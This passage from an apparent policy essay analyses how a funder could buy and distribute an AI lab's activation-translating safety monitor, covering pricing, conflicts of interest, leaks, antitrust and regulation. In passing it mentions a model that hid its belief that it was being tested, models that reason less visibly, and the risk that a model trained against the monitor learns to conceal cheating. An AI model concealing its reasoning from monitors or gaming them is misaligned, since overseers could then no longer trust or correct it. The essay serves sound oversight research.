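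Fermi's experience, like Whitney's, is a reason to settle the price and place the money with a third party in advance. Any later payments should depend on facts that the inventor can check. If they depend on how many developers use the technique, for example, the independent laboratory should count them and report the total to both sides. Otherwise the inventor would again lack the information needed to check the payments.

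### Scrutiny, exclusion and leaks

Restricted techniques get much less checking than published ones. A mistake in a secret answer key could make every recipient's model look safer than it is, and few people would be able to notice. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can test a complete attack by running its code, but subtler results often need human experts to check them. A funder would therefore have to pay several outside experts to look for mistakes.

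Partial secrecy can also confuse the public. On 2 December 2026, three federal bodies said that the cryptography findings posed no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency, one of the three, separately called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Caputo, Pantazi and Kay reported in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets. Outsiders could not judge the threat themselves because neither the companies nor the government had named the affected algorithms.

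Vetting and storage rules would probably hurt smaller developers most, because large companies can afford them much more easily. Regulators or corporate customers might also come to expect developers to use the restricted test, which would make access to it a commercial advantage. Congress feared something similar in 1954. Turchetti concludes that the government's control of atomic patents did favour large companies, which could use the inventions once the Commission had acquired them cheaply.

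But sharing the technique with more developers makes leaks more likely. If each recipient has a 2 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 10 percent with five recipients and about 45 percent with thirty. Vetting helps, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs had official access to the wartime bomb project and still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which had tested its own bomb by 1949. A single independent laboratory that ran the test for all thirty developers would avoid most of this risk, and small companies could use the test without paying for their own secure storage. That laboratory would be the obvious target for spies, so the funder would have to spend heavily on protecting it.

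## Pricing one safety technique: who pays, how much and who receives it

A funder setting a price in advance needs to know roughly what a technique is worth. A monitor that translates a model's internal activity into text is a useful example because developers increasingly need one and the basic method is already public.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the method, which was developed at Anthropic. A language model represents what it is processing as activations, which are long lists of numbers that people cannot read. The method adds two more copies of the model. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt numbers come close to the originals, so the description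 has to carry much of the information in the activation. Training does not directly reward true or readable descriptions, but on three Claude models the descriptions became more informative as training went on. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

Monitors of this kind matter more as models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Anthropic already uses monitors that translate internal activity into text, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

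Anthropic released its training code in May 2026, along with trained versions for popular open models. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced in *Circuits Updates* an improved version of another tool for reading a model's internal concepts, and released its code too. A funder therefore has no reason to buy the basic method. It might still want the know-how that turns the method into a working monitor for a commercial product, such as which activations to read, when a description justifies an alarm, how to limit the computation and which approaches failed. Suppose a laboratory has all of this and keeps it secret.

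### The two conditions

The laboratory will sell only if the payment covers what it loses:

**Seller's lowest price = lost competitive advantage + cost of transfer − gains in reputation**

The funder will buy only if the release does enough good:

**Buyer's highest price = (safety benefit if every rival adopts × share that adopts) − harm from capability spillover**

All the figures that follow are illustrative. The monitor helps the seller win cautious corporate customers, which is worth $60 million in profit over the year before rivals catch up. Transferring the monitor costs $15 million, mostly for engineers' time. The credit the seller gets for releasing it is worth $10 million, mainly through easier hiring. The seller's lowest price is therefore 60 + 15 − 10, or $65 million.

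The seller has five rivals of similar size, whose AI agents will cause an expected $2 billion of harm over the same year. The monitor would prevent a tenth of that, or $200 million, if all five used it. Three of them do, which reduces the benefit to $120 million. Engineers who can read a model's internal activity will also find and fix its weaknesses faster, and the funder puts the harm from the resulting gain in capability at $20 million. Its highest price is $100 million, so any price between $65 million and $100 million satisfies both sides. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

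| Assumption | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $65 million | $100 million | A deal is possible |
| Two rivals adopt instead of three | $65 million | $60 million | No deal |
| The advantage is worth $100 million | $105 million | $100 million | No deal |
| Spillover does $60 million of harm | $65 million | $60 million | No deal |
| The monitor prevents 5 percent of the harm | $65 million | $40 million | No deal |
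| Rivals would catch up in six months | $35 million | $50 million | A deal is possible |
| Reputation gains are worth $80 million | Below zero | $100 million | The seller should release it for free |

A deal is still possible when rivals catch up faster, because the seller's loss halves along with the benefit and the spillover. But the cost of transfer stays the same, so the purchase would no longer be worth making if rivals were only a few weeks behind. The seller would accept a lower price in every row if it also valued reducing the risk of a catastrophe at a rival, as in the three-laboratory example.

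The two sides may miss a possible deal because only the seller knows what its advantage is worth. Suppose the funder values the release at $100 million and thinks the seller's lowest price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $25 million and $145 million. To maximize the funder's expected gain, its best single offer is $62.5 million, halfway between $25 million and $100 million. The seller accepts 31 percent of the time. In another 31 percent of cases, the offer is too low even though the release is worth more to the funder than it costs the seller. Offering the full $100 million would secure the release in all of these cases but leave the funder with no gain.

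### The sums compared with safety funds and company valuations

The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, one of the larger public funds for this kind of research. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the project has raised £27 million (roughly $35 million), a little over half of the seller's lowest price in the starting example. It has chosen 60 proposals from more than 800 applications, which would receive an average of £450,000 each even if it spent the whole fund on them. The price of one monitor could support more than a hundred projects of that size. A funder would have to believe that the monitor was worth more than all of them, which is hard to justify when rivals can already download the basic method.

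The same $65 million payment would be tiny to the seller. In September, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Anthropic, which has since gone public, was aiming for more than $2 trillion. The payment is less than 0.005 percent of OpenAI's reported valuation. Nobody can measure a company's advantage precisely enough to rule out that sole use of the monitor would add a tenth of one percent to that valuation. If it did, the seller would want about $1.4 billion, forty times the Alignment Project's entire budget.

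Sums this small may also matter less to a laboratory than its leaders' views on safety. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Such a delay could easily cost more than the monitor's full price, and nobody paid Anthropic for it. A company willing to do this might release a monitor for free if someone asked. A company that cared only about its lead over competitors would probably refuse $65 million. Payment would work best on a laboratory between these extremes, or on one whose safety team wanted to release the monitor but could not get engineers' time to prepare it.

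### Who would pay

The rivals would benefit from the monitor, so they could pay for part of it. Suppose they would bear a quarter of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the rest. The three that adopt the monitor would then save $30 million between them. Even if they paid all of that, a government or foundation would have to add at least $35 million. If the seller publishes the monitor for everyone, each rival will prefer to let the others pay.

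Governments have the best reason to cover the public's share, but a single government would be paying for benefits that mostly go to other countries. One solution is to share the cost, as in the Alignment Project, which has support from British public bodies and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes. Its other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and OpenAI, which contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Company donations cause little difficulty while the project gives grants to outside researchers. But if it started buying techniques from laboratories, some donors could also be sellers, and OpenAI could recover its whole donation by selling the project one modest tool.

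A foundation that owns shares in the seller has a subtler conflict of interest. If it owns a quarter of the laboratory and pays $100 million when $65 million would have been enough, it overpays by $35 million but recovers $8.75 million through the value of its shares, so it has less reason to bargain hard. It also has a reason to avoid buying the techniques whose release would hurt the laboratory most, and those are the ones a laboratory is least likely to release for free. A foundation with shares in a rival has the opposite bias, because it gains when the seller gives up an advantage for a low price.

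These conflicts are hard to avoid because much of the money available for AI safety comes from AI companies and their investors. The OpenAI Foundation received about a quarter of OpenAI in the company's 2025 restructuring, and Amazon owns a large stake in Anthropic. Excluding all these donors would leave a fund too little money to buy much. A better rule would let them contribute but give them no say over which techniques the fund buys or what it pays. UK AISI already uses expert reviewers and a moderation board to assess grant proposals. A buyout fund would also need to publish its donors' shareholdings and have someone with no stake in any laboratory estimate the seller's loss.

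### Withholding and splitting

Once a fund starts paying for techniques, laboratories have a reason to hold back ones they would otherwise have published. Suppose a laboratory normally gives away nine small safety tools a year, each of which prevents $20 million of harm annually. A fund then buys its monitor. Releasing the monitor does $100 million of good and costs the laboratory $65 million, a net gain of $35 million whatever price the fund pays. But the laboratory then holds back the nine tools for six months in case the fund wants to buy those too. Each delay allows $10 million of harm, or $90 million in total, so the purchase leads to a net loss of $55 million.

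Offering payment can also reduce what a laboratory gains from sharing a technique, because it probably gets less credit for selling the technique than for giving it away. In the last row of the table, reputation gains of $80 million made a free release worthwhile. If an offer of money halves those gains, the lowest price the laboratory would accept rises from below zero to $35 million, and the fund has to pay for a technique it could have had for free.

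A fund could refuse to deal with any laboratory that published less than before, but the laboratory could make up the number with minor papers. The fund could buy only techniques that a laboratory had already kept secret for a year, but that would reward the delay. The most practical safeguard is probably to pay nothing for papers or basic code and to pay only for costly work that laboratories rarely do for free, such as adapting a monitor to a rival's systems. Laboratories would then gain less by withholding techniques, but the fund would also attract fewer of the techniques they keep secret for commercial reasons.

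The seller might also divide one method into several claims. A working monitor needs a model that writes the descriptions, a rule for choosing which activations to describe and a program that decides when to raise an alarm. Suppose the fund pays $65 million for the first two and then learns that the laboratory regards the alarm program as a separate invention. The first two are almost useless without it, so the fund would still gain by paying nearly $100 million for the missing part. It could then spend nearly $165 million in total on a monitor worth $100 million. Kremer's auction could overpay for complementary patents in a similar way. The fund can avoid this by writing one contract for a monitor that works on another developer's model, with every necessary part and a fixed period of updates included in the price.

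### Who should receive the monitor

Public release would reach the most developers, including small ones that might otherwise not be invited, but the seller and the funder could not control how developers used the monitor. The greatest danger is that a developer would train its model to produce innocent descriptions. The model might then learn to think about cheating in a form that the monitor could not translate, much as Google's model learned to take shortcuts without mentioning them. Under a contract, the funder could forbid recipients to train on the monitor's output and have an outside evaluator check that they complied.

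A contract with the seller's five main rivals therefore seems the better choice for the production version, since they cause most of the harm in the example and are few enough to inspect. The funder could release a simpler version for academics and smaller developers, who need less help with commercial traffic. The funder would also have to check which rivals signed up, because if the two most careless refused, 60 percent adoption would prevent much less than 60 percent of the avoidable harm.

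### Why a rival would use it

Even if the technique is free, a developer has to pay to train and run the monitor. Each new model has different activations, so the developer has to retrain the monitor for each one. The part of the monitor that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the model it monitors, so running it on every step of every task would be very expensive.

False alarms may cost more. Suppose a rival's agents carry out 10 million tasks a day, and 100 of those involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 80 of them and wrongly flags one harmless task in a thousand will produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If the rival stops every flagged task, it will annoy thousands of customers. If it instead pays $5 to check each alarm, it will spend about $18 million a year.

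In the running example, the monitor saves each adopter only $10 million, because the public bears most of the harm, so a rival facing costs of $18 million would turn it down. The funder could cover the difference by offering each rival a little over $8 million a year. Paying three rivals would raise the total cost from $65 million to about $89 million, still below the $100 million benefit. Paying all five would raise the total cost to about $105 million and the benefit to $180 million. Paying for adoption would therefore do more good than offering the seller a higher price.

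Publicity might persuade some rivals for less money. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that once a few candidates have named a practice, other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), likes the effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters. Either way, engineers are more likely to notice whether a company uses a well-known monitor than whether it uses it well.

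Competition over safety also affects the seller's price. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had tried to make safety something AI companies compete on. If that effort succeeds, a better monitor attracts more customers and staff, so its owner gives up more by sharing it. The owner may also get more credit for sharing, so whether the price rises or falls depends on which effect is larger.

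Liability could push rivals in the same direction. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for cargo lost in a storm because the boats lacked working radios that would have warned the crews of it, even though few other tugs carried them. A court could similarly find a developer careless if it rejected a proven, affordable monitor and its agent then hacked a hospital. The argument is stronger once the technique is available, because the developer can no longer say it didn't know how to build the monitor. Amodei wants any new AI law to leave companies liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees.

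### What competition law allows rivals to exchange

A sale to five rivals raises the question of what competitors may legally tell one another. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that American courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

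An exchange of code, settings and test results for a monitor would probably fall under the rule of reason, and the companies would have a good case. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees this treatment for qualifying joint research projects, including ones that exchange research information. If the companies notify the authorities, it also limits damages to the actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount. The 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information goes further and exempts exchanges about threats and defences from antitrust law. Felstead sees some merit in applying it to AI safety research but thinks Congress should explicitly say that it applies. The 2015 law also has an expiry date, so a long contract should not depend on it.

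An agreement to limit what the companies sell would be much riskier. The joint research law does not protect agreements that restrict output, and Felstead considers a joint promise to pause development a hard case, however useful it might be. If the rivals agreed among themselves to install a monitor that slowed all their products, a customer might argue that this also restricted output. They could also get into trouble by discussing release dates or jointly pressing the seller for a lower price. The funder can reduce these risks by signing a separate contract with each company, so that each decides for itself whether to use the monitor, and by having an independent laboratory relay the technical information.

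That arrangement has a drawback, since engineers learn faster by working together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that direct cooperation between laboratories allows a deeper exchange of expertise than a body such as the Frontier Model Forum can arrange. In 2024 Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. That December, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission instead withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still ask the Justice Department to review a specific proposal. That would be sensible for a purchase of this size, although the monitor would lose some of its useful life during the review.

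OpenAI has said that it needs no exemption for its current work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so fear of the law may be a smaller obstacle than it was. Even with a complete exemption, a laboratory would still need a reason to share its monitor.

### Requiring release

A law could require AI developers to share safety techniques. That would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a statute are not making an agreement with one another. Neither of the two main American plans from autumn 2026 contains such a requirement.

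On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI) with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Google, xAI and Meta. The accord has four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor and give a committee of independent directors oversight of the whole system. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

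A best practice could be as general as "monitor your models' internal activity", which would not tell anyone how to do it. In this respect the accord is slightly weaker than the commitments seven AI companies made to the White House in 2023. Those were also voluntary and did not specify methods, but they included sharing information across the industry on managing AI risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). The accord may help more with adoption, since a company that has promised to monitor its models needs a good way to do it.

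Amodei's November plan would be law and is much stricter. Stanton reports that companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, report serious incidents, submit to mandatory testing and give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block dangerous models, and the plan would limit how fast AI could improve. Sensitive information would go to independent evaluators or regulators. None of the five principles would make a laboratory give a method to its rivals, and Amodei separately wants strong security for "algorithmic secrets" to keep them from China. Amodei expects other companies to adopt published safety techniques, but would let the inventor decide whether to publish.

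Existing transparency rules have the same limit. California and New York require developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The policy framework Anthropic (2026) proposed in June would add disclosures of results, risks and incidents. A rival could learn from these documents that a monitor had caught a dangerous model, but not how to build the monitor.

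The evaluators in Amodei's plan could still make a purchase easier. With an employee's access, they would know which unpublished techniques a laboratory used and how much it relied on them. With the laboratory's permission, they could confirm to a funder that a monitor worked and that the laboratory had no plans to publish it, which would help the funder avoid paying for something it was about to get for free. Arago played a similar role in the purchase of the daguerreotype.

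Compelling a laboratory to hand over the monitor would probably require a new law and compensation, since trade secrets can count as property. A law requiring every frontier developer to detect misbehaviour in its models' internal activity to a set standard might achieve more. If it would cost each of the five rivals $30 million to meet that standard on its own, together they would pay up to $150 million for a monitor that already met it. That is more than twice the seller's lowest price in the example, so the sale might not need a donor.

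The seller could also refuse to sell, leaving its rivals unable to release new models until they caught up. Its advantage would then be worth far more than $60 million. A law of this kind should therefore let an arbitrator set a price if the companies cannot agree, as American pesticide law does for safety data, and should cover the transfer of know-how. It should also specify the result a monitor must achieve rather than the method, so that a rival with a better idea can use it.

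Congress is unlikely to pass such a law quickly. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but one political scientist Stanton interviewed expected Trump to veto any regulation they passed. A foundation could sign a contract with a willing laboratory much sooner. It could start by buying something small, such as the engineers' time to install one monitor at one rival, and learn what the transfer costs before offering tens of millions of dollars for the rest.
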